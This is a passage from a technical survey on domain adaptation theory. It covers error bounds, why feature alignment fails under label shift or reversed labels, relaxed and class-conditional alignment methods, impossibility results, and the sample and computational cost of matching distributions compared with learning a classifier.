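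$$\varepsilon_S(h\circ g)+\varepsilon_T(h\circ g)=1$$

for every $h$. Reducing the source error to zero raises the target error to 100%.

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds. Suppose $\mathcal H$ contains all rules that output 1 on a single interval. Going from the raw inputs to the aligned features lowers half the discrepancy from 1 to 0 and raises $\lambda^*$ from 0 to 1. Their sum stays the same, but the learner can measure only the discrepancy.

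A map $g$ that sends each positive input $x$ to $2-x$, reversing the order of the target, would have worked. The features are again uniform between 0 and 1, and the rule "answer 1 above 1/2" makes no errors on either distribution. As with the day and night images, the training objective does not favor either map. The example proves only that a harmful map can exist. A network trained by gradient descent might usually find a better one, but the bound does not guarantee this.

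In this example, one rule labels both distributions correctly, so covariate shift holds for the raw inputs, but it fails for the features. Johansson and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever $g$ gives different inputs the same feature. If the source and target contain those inputs in different proportions, the label probabilities given that feature can differ between the two. Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces $\lambda^*$ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. This term is zero if covariate shift holds in the feature space, but checking that also requires target labels.

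### When the label shares differ

The yard camera also showed that perfect alignment forces errors when source and target have different label shares. Zhao and colleagues derive a lower bound on these errors from the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M=(P+Q)/2$, it is

$$D_{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum P\log_2\frac PM+\tfrac12\sum Q\log_2\frac QM.$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no value in common. Its square root, $d_{JS}$, obeys the triangle inequality. Let $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ be the distributions of true labels and $\hat Y_S$ and $\hat Y_T$ the distributions of predicted labels. Then

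$$d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)\le d_{JS}(Y_S,\hat Y_S)+d_{JS}(\hat Y_S,\hat Y_T)+d_{JS}(\hat Y_T,Y_T).$$

The predictions depend only on the features, so the middle term can't exceed the distance between the feature distributions, $d_{JS}(P_S^g,P_T^g)$. The first and last terms are at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_S}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$, because true and predicted label shares can differ by no more than the error rate. Therefore

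$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_S}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_T}\ge d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(P_S^g,P_T^g).$$

If the right-hand side is not negative, squaring both sides and using $(\sqrt a+\sqrt b)^2\le2(a+b)$ gives the theorem:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ge\tfrac12\left(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(P_S^g,P_T^g)\right)^2.$$

The derivation never requires source and target to share an extractor, so training a separate one for each doesn't avoid the problem.

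Suppose the source has equal numbers of cats and dogs, while the target has 75% cats and 25% dogs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between these label distributions is about 0.049. Under perfect alignment, by the theorem, the source and target errors add up to at least 0.024.

Counting predictions, as in the camera example, gives a much higher figure. If the classifier predicts "dog" for a share $r$ of each distribution, its source error is at least $|r-0.5|$ and its target error is at least $|r-0.25|$, so their sum is at least 0.25. A classifier with no source error therefore has a target error of at least 0.25, which matches the limit in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* for the same example.

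The theorem's figure is ten times too low because, when label shares differ only slightly, the Jensen–Shannon divergence shrinks with the square of the difference, while the number of forced errors shrinks in proportion to it. If the target had 62.5% cats, the count would give 0.125 and the theorem about 0.006. Exact alignment does force errors when label shares differ, as the theorem states, but the theorem's figure is too low to estimate how many.

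The count extends to imperfect alignment. Let $t$ be the total variation distance between the feature distributions, the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of features. The cat and dog errors then add up to at least $0.25-t$. A classifier can therefore be perfect on both distributions only if $t$ is at least 0.25, in which case the best domain classifier is right at least 62.5% of the time on equal numbers of source and target examples. DANN trains its extractor to push that accuracy towards 50%, and any value below 62.5% rules out a perfect classifier here.

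Equal label shares don't make alignment safe. In the example with reversed labels, each class makes up half of each distribution. Both the theorem and the count give a lower bound of zero, but the errors add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues cite this example as evidence that their bound isn't tight.

### Relaxed alignment

One reply is to ask for less than a perfect match. *Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* only requires that no feature be much more common in the target than in the source:

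$$\frac{P_T^g(z)}{P_S^g(z)}\le1+\beta\quad\text{for every feature }z.$$

In the cat and dog example, cats are 1.5 times as common in the target as in the source and dogs are half as common, so $\beta=0.5$ allows a perfect classifier. If a feature also has the same label in both distributions, the target error is at most $(1+\beta)\,\varepsilon_S$. A larger $\beta$ allows larger differences in label shares but loosens this bound. The learner has to choose $\beta$ without knowing the target's label shares.

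Relaxing the match doesn't prevent reversed labels, since a perfect match with reversed labels also satisfies the relaxed condition. The paper rules them out by assuming that the target's raw inputs form connected groups, each with a single label and some inputs that the source can also produce. If $g$ is continuous and leaves a gap between the source classes, it can't split a connected group across the gap, so the whole group ends up on the same side as the inputs it shares with the source. For example, the source might contain small and medium cats and dogs, and the target medium and large ones. The large animals are then classified correctly because they are connected to the medium ones. The argument doesn't apply when source and target share no inputs, a limitation stated in the paper.

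The paper first tests relaxed alignment on synthetic data in which one class makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.8. Ordinary training reached 89.4% accuracy on the target, while DANN reached 59.1%. With $\beta=2$, four of the five relaxed methods averaged above 99%. The fifth averaged 66.4% and varied widely between runs, but it also exceeded 99% with $\beta=4$.

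The results were less consistent on MNIST and USPS, two collections of handwritten digits. The source contained all ten digits in equal numbers, and the target contained either all ten or only five. When the target has only five, each is about twice as common as in the source, so $\beta$ must be at least about 1. The table gives target accuracy in per cent, with the range over two relaxed methods at $\beta=1$, 2 and 4.

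| Source → target | Target digits | Ordinary training | DANN | Relaxed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 71.6–81.0 |
| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 48.7–67.5 |
| MNIST → USPS | all | 66.7 | 78.5 | 72.3–82.0 |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 68.2–86.6 |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 34.7–45.4 |
| USPS → MNIST | all | 49.4 | 81.9 | 58.5–78.8 |

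With five digits missing from the target, DANN did worse than ordinary training in three of four comparisons. Relaxed alignment beat DANN in 22 of 24 results, but did worse than ordinary training in five of them. When the target had all ten digits, DANN clearly helped, and on USPS → MNIST it beat every relaxed version.

### Matching each class separately

Another reply is to match cats with cats and dogs with dogs, and let their proportions differ. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call the resulting condition generalized label shift:

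$$P_S(g(x)\mid y)=P_T(g(x)\mid y)\quad\text{for every label }y.$$

Ordinary label shift assumes that the raw inputs in each class have the same distribution in the source and target data, which is often false. Drawings and photographs of cats, for instance, look different, but some representation may give them the same distribution. If a representation does this for every class, the source and target errors of a classifier built on it add up to at most twice its error rate on the source class it classifies worst. A perfect classifier is also possible under this condition, even if the share of each label differs between source and target.

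Matching the classes directly requires target labels. Pseudo-labels can replace them, but the match is then only as good as the classifier it is meant to improve. In the example with reversed labels, a classifier that is perfect on the source gives every target input the wrong pseudo-label, yet both classes match perfectly between source and target when the target inputs are grouped by these pseudo-labels.

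Tachet des Combes and colleagues take an indirect route. They estimate how much more common each class is in the target, with weights $w_y=P_T(y)/P_S(y)$, and align the target features with the reweighted source features. The weights come from the classifier's own confusion matrix. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of dogs and 80% of cats. On the source, where the classes are equal, it correctly answers "dog" for 45% of all images and mistakes a cat for a dog in 10%. If it answers "dog" for 37.5% of target images, the weights satisfy

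$$
\begin{aligned}
0.45\,w_{\text{dog}}+0.10\,w_{\text{cat}}&=0.375,\\
0.05\,w_{\text{dog}}+0.40\,w_{\text{cat}}&=0.625.
\end{aligned}
$$

The solution is $w_{\text{dog}}=0.5$ and $w_{\text{cat}}=1.5$, which reweights the 50/50 source to match the target's 25% dogs and 75% cats. During training, the method updates these weights after each pass through the data.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues compared DANN with and without the weights on 100 pairs of digit datasets with various classes left out. The weights improved accuracy on all 100, by 6.6 percentage points on average. They also removed 70% of the source examples from half of the classes in four standard collections of images, with these target accuracies in per cent:

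| Method | Digits | VisDA | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.7 | 49.0 | 75.7 | 51.3 |
| DANN | 83.2 | 52.9 | 76.2 | 51.8 |
| DANN with estimated weights | 92.5 | 60.2 | 82.6 | 57.6 |
| DANN with true weights | 94.5 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 60.9 |

On the two Office collections, plain DANN gained only about half a percentage point over no adaptation, and the estimated weights added about six more. On the original collections, where classes are fairly balanced, the weights added between 1.2 and 2.7 points. A further test on the digits showed that most of DANN's lost accuracy came from matching the wrong class proportions. Applying the true weights only to the classification loss raised accuracy from 83.2% to 84.5%, while applying them only to the domain loss raised it to 94.4%.

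All these figures are based on the best test accuracy each method reached during training, and identifying that best result requires target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy falls as training continues. Users without target labels should expect lower accuracy.

Estimating the weights also doesn't reveal whether the representation has swapped the classes. Suppose it places all target cats among the source dogs and all target dogs among the source cats. A classifier that is perfect on the source then predicts "dog" for 75% of the target, and the estimated weights are 1.5 for dogs and 0.5 for cats. With these weights the features match perfectly, so training doesn't correct the swap, even though every target prediction is wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the estimated weights are stable once source error and mismatch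 reach zero, but note that stable weights are not necessarily the true ones. Their proof that matching the reweighted features is enough assumes that each class occupies its own region of the feature space, and that this region is the same in source and target.

### When matching is unnecessary

Under covariate shift with support overlap, a classifier that is right on every possible source input is also right on every target input, even if some inputs are much more common in one distribution than in the other. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't always require matching the distributions.

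Johansson and colleagues compare two problems. In the first, the source covers the whole target but with different frequencies, while in the second it leaves out a significant part of the target. Only the first problem can be solved from the available data without further assumptions, yet the second pair of distributions has a smaller MMD.

They propose measuring the lack of overlap instead. Their measure, $d_{\text{supp}}$, is the additional probability that the target gives to features where the source density is below a chosen threshold and also below the target density. With error rate as the loss, their bound has the form

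$$\varepsilon_T\le\text{weighted source error}+d_{\text{supp}}+\eta.$$

The weights are density ratios where the source density exceeds the threshold, and 1 elsewhere. The last term, $\eta$, measures how much more error the representation's loss of information causes on the target than on the source. For the yard camera, a representation might discard the faint outlines that distinguish people in the dark, which would barely change accuracy by day but could greatly reduce it at night. $\eta$ is zero if $g$ is invertible, but an invertible $g$ can't create overlap that the raw inputs lack. In general, $\eta$ can't be measured without target labels.

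Johansson and colleagues used the full MNIST collection as the source and removed more and more digits from the target. The source always covered the target, so ordinary training was a good baseline. DANN's accuracy fell steadily as they removed digits. When they kept DANN's features and retrained only the label predictor on target labels, accuracy almost reached that of a network trained entirely on target labels. The features still contained the information needed to recognize the digits, but the label predictor trained on the source did not use it correctly.

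Matching can still help when the training and deployment data don't overlap. MNIST-M places the MNIST digits over colour photographs, so none of its images can occur in MNIST. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ordinary training on MNIST reached over 55% accuracy on MNIST-M, methods that also used unlabelled MNIST-M images reached over 80%, and training with MNIST-M labels reached over 95%. In their own tests, DANN helped on MNIST-M when the label shares of the two datasets differed slightly, but not when they differed a lot.

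The transfer exponent, which Hanneke and Kpotufe introduced in 2019, measures directly how well accuracy carries over. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe it for a source and target that share a labelling rule. The exponent is a number $\gamma>0$ such that, for some constant $C$ and every classifier in the class,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)^\gamma\le C\,\varepsilon_S(h).$$

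With $C=1$ and $\gamma=1$, the target error never exceeds the source error. With $C=1$ and $\gamma=2$, a source error of 1% guarantees only that the target error is at most 10%. To guarantee a target error of at most 1%, the source error must be 0.01% or lower.

Unlike the discrepancy, the exponent depends on the direction of transfer. Suppose the correct rule outputs 1 above some threshold between −1 and 1, and the learner considers only such rules. If the source is uniform on [−1, 1] and the target lies in [−2, −1] and [1, 2], every threshold in the class is perfect on the target, so transfer is as easy as possible. If the source and target switch places, every threshold is perfect on the source, so the learner cannot tell from source data which threshold is right, and no finite exponent exists. Half the discrepancy is 1 in both directions.

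### What no learner can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considers three assumptions in unsupervised domain adaptation: covariate shift, a small discrepancy, and a small joint optimal error. No algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

Johansson and colleagues summarize one of these results as showing that covariate shift and a small discrepancy don't determine the target labels. For example, suppose the source contains the even numbers from 1 to 1,000, the target contains the odd ones, and each classifier answers 1 for every number from some cut-off upwards. Any two such classifiers disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, which contains almost equally many even and odd ones, so half the discrepancy is at most 0.002. Suppose also that every source label is 1. The target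 labels could be all 1 or all 0, and covariate shift holds either way because no input occurs in both distributions. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so its two target error rates average 50%. The missing assumption is that $\lambda^*$ is small. It is almost 1 when the target labels are all 0.

The threshold example shows that covariate shift and a small $\lambda^*$ don't guarantee accurate predictions on the target either. When the source inputs lie on either side of the target inputs, one threshold classifies both distributions perfectly, so $\lambda^*$ is zero. But thresholds at −1 and 1 both fit the source, and they give every target input opposite labels.

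If the discrepancy and $\lambda^*$ are both small on the raw inputs, Ben-David and colleagues' bound guarantees a small target error for any classifier with a small source error. Ordinary training is then enough, and matching the distributions can add little.

Feature alignment needs a representation that both matches the distributions and allows a perfect classifier. Johansson and colleagues show that alignment can fail even when such a representation exists. Each input in their example has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 when the second is positive. The coordinates have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly. A classifier that uses the second coordinate is also perfect on the target, while one that uses the first gets every target input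 wrong. The learner can't determine which coordinate to use from the source labels and the unlabelled target data.

### Worst cases and average cases

These theorems require the learner to guard against every labelling that fits the data, however implausible. Dong and colleagues assume covariate shift and start instead from a probability distribution over possible problems, each made up of a source, a target and a labelling rule. The best learner updates these probabilities on the data it sees, then gives each target input its most probable label.

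Suppose only two labelling rules fit the data and they give opposite labels to every target input, as in the impossibility examples. If the two rules are equally probable, no learner can average less than 50% error. If experience with similar problems makes one rule 95% probable, the best learner chooses that rule and averages 5% error, but its error is 100% if the other rule is correct.

To measure this difficulty, Dong and colleagues define the posterior target label uncertainty

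$$U=E_T\left[-\sum_y\rho(y\mid x)\log_2\rho(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $\rho(y\mid x)$ is the probability of label $y$ for target input $x$, given everything the learner has seen. It is 0 when the data settle every target label. With two classes it is 1 when the data reveal nothing, and in the 95% example it is about 0.29. For $k>2$ classes, every learner's average error is at least $(U-1)/\log_2(k-1)$. With ten classes and an uncertainty of 2 bits, that is about 32%.

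This measure can distinguish cases that the transfer exponent can't. In the threshold example with the source on the outside, if every threshold between −1 and 1 is equally likely, the best learner averages 25% error. If the source extends inwards to −1/2 and 1/2, the best learner averages about 6%, because the source now reveals the exact threshold half of the time. No finite transfer exponent covers all the possible thresholds in either case.

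In another of their examples, the unlabelled target data supply the information missing from the source labels. The source lies on a vertical line segment centred on the origin, and the target lies on a parallel segment of the same length centred on $(1,c)$, with $c$ unknown. The boundary between the classes always runs through both centres. The source labels reveal which side of the boundary is class 1, and the position of the target reveals $c$, so the best learner makes no errors. Yet the two segments don't overlap, and transfer looks very hard or impossible by both the discrepancy and the transfer exponent. Matching also works here, because sliding the target segment onto the source segment without flipping it gives every target input the right label.

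The probabilities are hard to choose in practice. Dong and colleagues assume that the learner knows how likely each combination of source, target and labelling rule is, but nobody knows this for photographs or emails. They also define a version of $U$ that needs only a sample of target inputs, but it depends on the same probabilities.

### What recent bounds can estimate

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) offers a bound whose shift terms can be estimated from samples without such probabilities. It builds on the paper's pairing of inputs by optimal transport. $S_{\text{cov}}$ is the transport cost, including a term that smooths the plan, and $S_{\text{cpt}}$ is the average distance between the paired label distributions. With $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ now standing for average losses, the argument gives

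$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+L_hL'\,S_{\text{cov}}+L\,S_{\text{cpt}}.$$

Here $L_h$ limits how quickly the classifier's output can change with its input, and $L'$ and $L$ limit how quickly the loss can change with the output and the label. The bound doesn't include $\lambda^*$, and it covers regression as well as classification. The paper also gives estimators for both shift terms and proves that they converge. One of them corrects the usual estimate of transport cost, which tends to be too high when the data have many dimensions.

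The multipliers can still make the bound loose. For cross-entropy loss, which is common in training neural networks, $L'$ is 100 when predicted probabilities are kept between 0.01 and 0.99, so even a small transport cost can make the bound much larger than the actual loss.

The concept term would reveal the reversed labels in Zhao and colleagues' example. Without smoothing, the aligned features have $S_{\text{cov}}=0$ and $S_{\text{cpt}}=1$. But $S_{\text{cpt}}$ compares source labels with target labels, so estimating it requires labelled target examples, which are unavailable in unsupervised domain adaptation.

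## Theory of cost: the data and computation needed to match and to classify

The bounds on target error do not show how much data it takes to match two distributions, or whether learning a classifier takes more or less. Which task needs more data depends mostly on how simple the classifier is and how exact the match has to be.

### Learning a rule and comparing distributions

Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class $\mathcal H$ of rules, at least one of which labels every input correctly, and picks any rule that fits all $m$ labelled examples. A rule with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits all of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The probability that at least one such rule fits them all is therefore at most $|\mathcal H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which is no more than $\delta$ if

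$$m\ge\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With this many examples, the learner's rule has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

For example, suppose each input has 20 binary features and the label equals one of them. The learner knows this but doesn't know which feature, so the class has 20 rules. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 120 examples. If the features behave like independent coin flips, every wrong rule errs on half the inputs, and 9 examples are enough.

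The same 20 features allow $k=2^{20}$ different inputs, a little over a million, and a full match must get each one's probability right. In the worst case, testing whether two unknown distributions over $k$ outcomes are equal or clearly different takes on the order of $k^{2/3}$ examples, and estimating their total variation distance takes on the order of $k/\log k$. The table compares these rates with those for learning. The last two columns leave out constants that depend on the desired accuracy, so they give only a rough scale.

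| Binary features | Learning the rule | Testing equality | Estimating the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 106 | 100 | 150 |
| 20 | 120 | 10,000 | 76,000 |
| 40 | 134 | 110 million | 40 billion |

Comparing distributions takes many samples because the evidence lies in repeated inputs. Suppose the source is uniform over all million inputs and the target is uniform over a random half of them. Two target inputs coincide about twice as often as two source inputs, but 120 inputs form only 7,140 pairs, so a sample of that size from either distribution almost never contains a repeat. The two samples then look alike, even though the total variation distance is 1/2. With 10,000 inputs from each, about 95 target pairs and 48 source pairs coincide, which is enough to reveal the difference. The worst case is harder, because a few common inputs produce most of the repeats and hide differences among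 the rare inputs. The shift does not matter to the classifier in this example, since a label that equals the seventh feature does so in either half.

For continuous inputs, the Wasserstein distance is similarly hard to estimate. Two samples from the same distribution consist of different points, and in $d>2$ dimensions the typical gap between neighbouring points shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$. The error of the estimate can shrink just as slowly, in which case halving it takes $2^d$ times as many examples, or about a thousand times as many in 10 dimensions and a million in 20. Estimates of MMD with a bounded kernel improve as $1/\sqrt n$ in any number of dimensions, although a very wide kernel can still make the shift hard to detect.

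Classification needs little data in these comparisons only because the class of candidate classifiers is small. If a learner assumes only that nearby inputs mostly share a label, the data it needs grows rapidly with the input dimension $d$, much as it does for matching. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) bounds the error of labelling each target input like its nearest source example, and the part of the bound that depends on the sample size $m$ shrinks as $m^{-1/(d+1)}$.

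Unlabelled examples are also easier to collect than labelled ones. A camera that saves one image per second collects 76,000 unlabelled images in 21 hours (although consecutive images are far from independent), while a person has to look at each of the 120 labelled ones. This ease of collection can make up for needing several hundred times as many unlabelled examples, but not for needing the 40 billion in the last row.

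### When the weights have a bound

In the example with 20 features, the learner can often do without the comparison. Suppose the source and target share the labelling rule, and no weight $w(x)$ exceeds $B$. Then, for every classifier $h$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)=E_S\big[w(x)\,\mathbf 1[h(x)\ne y]\big]\le B\,\varepsilon_S(h),$$

where $\mathbf 1[h(x)\neq y]$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A source error of at most $\varepsilon/B$ guarantees a target error of at most $\varepsilon$. If the class contains the shared rule, that takes $B$ times as many source examples. With $B=4$, the learner needs about 480 labelled source examples instead of 120, and no target data at all. Ben-David draws the same conclusion for any learner that can make its source error arbitrarily small.

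This guarantee weakens when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best possible source error is 10%, then $B=4$ guarantees only that the target error is at most 40%. $B$ also has to be assumed, because estimating it from data requires comparing the source and target distributions, which the argument was meant to avoid.

$B$ can be large even when every feature shifts only a little. If 20 independent features each equal 1 in 50% of source inputs and 60% of target inputs, the largest weight is $1.2^{20}$, or about 38, and the guarantee requires about 4,600 source examples. That is far more than needed, because a learner that picks the third feature when the seventh is correct errs exactly where the two differ, which is on 50% of source inputs and 48% of target inputs. Ben-David therefore defines the ratio between source and target relative to a chosen collection of sets of inputs. Bounding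 the ratio at every input is the strictest choice, but here it is enough to bound it on the sets where some rule in the class errs.

### When only the target has a simple rule

The argument above requires a class that fits the source. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) instead consider a learner that is given a small class containing a perfect rule for the target. Source and target share one labelling rule, but the class need not contain a good approximation to that rule on the source.

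Let $X$ be the set of possible inputs, $s$ the number of labelled source examples and $t$ the number of unlabelled target examples. As Ben-David states the theorem, every finite $X$ has a class for which no algorithm can guarantee a target error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if

$$s+t<\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|}.$$

This holds for $\varepsilon+\delta<1/2$, even if no weight exceeds 2. The class has a VC dimension of 1, which means it can label one input either way but can't label any two inputs in all four possible ways. For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, the total must be at least 916 examples with 20 binary features and at least 938,000 with 40.

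In a hypothetical example, half of $2^{20}$ (about a million) inputs have label 1 and half have label 0, in no discernible pattern. The source is uniform over all the inputs, and the target is uniform over either those labelled 1 or those labelled 0. Either "always 1" or "always 0" is therefore a perfect rule for the target, and a single labelled target example would show which. Without one, the learner has to find a target input that also appears among the labelled source examples. With $s$ labelled source examples and $t$ unlabelled target examples, the expected number of matching pairs is $st/2^{20}$, and the learner needs about 1,600 examples of each kind to choose the correct rule with 95% probability.

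Here the classification problem has only two candidate answers, so nearly all of the difficulty lies in relating one distribution to the other. This is the clearest support for the claim that matching can be harder than classification, but it depends on the labels having no pattern. If nearby inputs usually share a label, a source example only needs to be close to a target input to be informative. Ben-David's nearest-neighbour guarantee relies on this.

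A learner can also use fewer labelled source examples if it has more unlabelled target inputs. In the invented case, 100 labelled source examples and 25,000 unlabelled target inputs work as well as 1,600 of each. Ben-David and Urner prove that such a trade is possible in several settings. The total number of examples must still grow with the number of possible inputs, but the learner needs only as many source labels as the VC dimension would ordinarily require.

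Sometimes target inputs are necessary even when the weights are bounded. In another of Ben-David's examples, the learner must output a half-space, a rule that assigns one label to each side of a flat boundary. No half-space fits the source well, and many fit it equally badly. Which one is best on the target depends on which of two regions contains more of the target distribution, and the learner cannot determine that from any amount of source data. Ben-David's solution labels the target inputs from their nearest source neighbours and then trains the half-space on them, without estimating any weights.

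### Estimating weights that have no bound

Liu and colleagues compare the cost of estimating unbounded weights with the cost of the task that uses them. Their task is regression, which predicts a number instead of a label. The learner has $n$ labelled source examples for the regression and $N$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution for the weights. If all powers of the weights have finite averages, their method comes close to the best possible rate for every level of smoothness they consider, provided that

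$$N\ge n^{1+1/(2\iota)}.$$

The number $\iota\ge1/2$ measures how smooth the relative density ratio is. With 1,000 labelled examples and constants left out, this amounts to a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution for the roughest ratios ($\iota=1/2$), about 32,000 for $\iota=1$ and about 5,600 for $\iota=2$.

Liu and colleagues conclude that estimating an unbounded ratio is harder than the adaptation it serves. Their theorem does not prove this, because it shows that this many unlabelled inputs are sufficient but not that they are necessary. Their guarantee does get worse with fewer inputs in some cases. For example, if $N=n$ and both the ratio and the regression function are as rough as the theory allows, the guaranteed error shrinks as $n^{-1/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 256 times as much data instead of 16 times. They also note that a learner who knows the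 true weights reaches the near-optimal rate without this extra sample.

Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, study when regression needs no weights. If the weights are bounded, ordinary training on the source converges at the same rate on the target as on the source. If the probability of large weights falls at least exponentially with their size, the target error is at most about $\log n$ times the source error, plus a small extra term. For two normal distributions with different means, this factor can grow faster than any power of $\log n$, but more slowly than any power of $n$.

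A simulation compared three versions of the training loss for neural networks trained on source data with five input variables. The first used no weights, the second used weights estimated with 500 unlabelled target inputs, and the third used the true weights. The table gives the mean squared error on the target, averaged over 100 runs.

| Noise | Source examples | No weights | Estimated weights | True weights |
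|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 0.623 | 2.080 | 0.819 |
| Low | 3,000 | 0.119 | 0.332 | 0.193 |
| High | 500 | 2.000 | 3.691 | 2.435 |
| High | 3,000 | 0.480 | 1.344 | 0.851 |

Training without weights did best in every row, even compared with training on the true weights. A plausible reason is that weighting adds variance. For these distributions $E_S[w(x)^2]$ is 6, so weighting reduces 3,000 source examples to an effective sample size of 500. Flexible networks also have little need for weights.

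The estimated weights are also inaccurate. In a separate test by Xu and colleagues, increasing the number of examples from 200 to 3,000 reduced the mean squared error of the estimated ratio on the target from 0.390 to 0.051 with one input variable, but only from 64.1 to 37.1 with five. They caution that ordinary training is not always near-optimal, and cite a form of kernel regression that can converge more slowly on the target than on the source.

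Kernel mean matching has not been proven to need less data than learning either. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, study how to estimate the target average of a bounded function $f$ to within $\varepsilon$. If the weights are at most $B$ and $f$ has a kernel norm of at most $M$ (a larger norm allows a rougher function), the standard analysis of kernel mean matching guarantees this accuracy with about $(MB/\varepsilon)^2$ labelled source examples and $(M/\varepsilon)^2$ unlabelled target inputs. Fitting $f$ by regression on the source and averaging the predictions over the target inputs has a guarantee with the same two sample sizes. Adil and Błasiok add that kernel mean matching often works better in practice, which a finer analysis would have to explain.

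### Matching only what the classifiers can detect

Advocates of matching have a good reply to the figures of 10,000 and 76,000 examples. A method doesn't have to match a million probabilities if only a few differences affect the classifiers in the class. The discrepancy $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ counts only those differences. With 20 single-feature rules, there are 190 pairs of rules, and the discrepancy depends on how often each pair disagrees in the source and in the target. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, estimating all 190 differences to within 0.05 with 95% probability takes at most

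$$\frac{\ln(2\times190/0.05)}{0.05^2}\approx3{,}600$$

inputs from each distribution. This is about a twentieth of 76,000, though still 30 times the number of examples needed to learn the rule.

Most of that remaining gap comes from the assumption that one rule is perfect. A learner can then discard any other rule at its first error, so the number of examples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon$, whereas the number needed to estimate how often something happens grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the label agrees with the right feature only 80% of the time, the learner has to estimate error rates as well, and the same inequality gives a requirement of about 5,300 labelled examples to find a rule within 0.05 of the best. So with noisy labels, estimating the discrepancy takes about as many examples as learning does.

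This holds for infinite classes too. Redko and colleagues present bounds on the gap between the true discrepancy and its estimate from $m$ examples. The bounds depend on a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$ and on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its classifiers can fit random labels. They point out that these bounds closely resemble the usual ones for learning a classifier.

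The restricted comparison can be much easier, for example with threshold rules on a single measurement. An inequality quoted by Vapnik and colleagues implies that, for any distribution, 738 examples are enough to estimate the share of inputs below every threshold to within 0.05 with 95% probability. Estimating the density ratio is an ill-posed problem, so an estimate from the same examples can be very uncertain.

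### The cost in computation

The discrepancy can be hard to compute even with enough examples to determine it. For the 20 single-feature rules, a program can check all 190 pairs on 7,200 inputs in a fraction of a second. Such a search is infeasible for richer classes such as half-spaces, which can split 1,000 points in 20 dimensions in more than $10^{41}$ ways.

Even the simpler $\mathcal H$-divergence depends on the lowest error any domain classifier in the class can reach. When no half-space separates the two samples, finding the half-space with the lowest error is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time polynomial in the number of examples and features, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

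Learning the labels is equally hard unless a half-space separates the classes, in which case linear programming finds one quickly. Source and target inputs usually overlap, so a perfect domain classifier rarely exists, even when a perfect label classifier does. The learner can then find the label classifier efficiently but may have no efficient way to compute the discrepancy.

In practice, engineers train the domain classifier with a smoother loss such as logistic loss, which is fast but may not find the best classifier. Apart from sampling error, any domain classifier gives only a lower bound on the true discrepancy, so a badly trained one makes the distributions look better matched than they are. This failure is harder to notice than a badly trained label predictor, which has a high source error.

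A discrepancy that Kuroki and colleagues proposed in 2019 reduces the work by comparing every classifier only with the best source classifier, instead of comparing all pairs. In the example with 20 features, this leaves 19 comparisons instead of 190. Redko and colleagues report that this discrepancy is much easier to estimate for classification error, and that the resulting bound on the target error is never looser than the original. For some classes of classifiers and source distributions, efficient tests can also confirm that a discrepancy is small without computing it exactly.

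### When matching is the easier problem

Matching takes almost no data or computation when the learner knows how the source data were selected. Suppose a hospital has doctors label every scan of a patient over 70 but only one in ten scans of younger patients, chosen at random. If the target is the whole collection of scans, each labelled scan of a younger patient should count ten times as much as one of an older patient. The hospital knows these weights before anyone looks at a scan, while learning to classify the scans may take many thousands of labels.

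Knowing the form of the shift can help almost as much. Adil and Błasiok prove that if source and target are normal distributions that lie close together, with independent coordinates of equal variance, about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples from each are enough to estimate the target average of any function with values between −1 and 1. For general normal distributions, the number is about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. The function, which could be the error of a finished classifier, can be arbitrarily complicated because the method estimates only the two distributions. With 20 dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the first formula gives 8,000 examples, leaving out constants.

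Their guarantees for broader families are much weaker. They analyse weights from logistic regression when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal, gamma or Poisson family. The number of examples their theorem requires grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 256.

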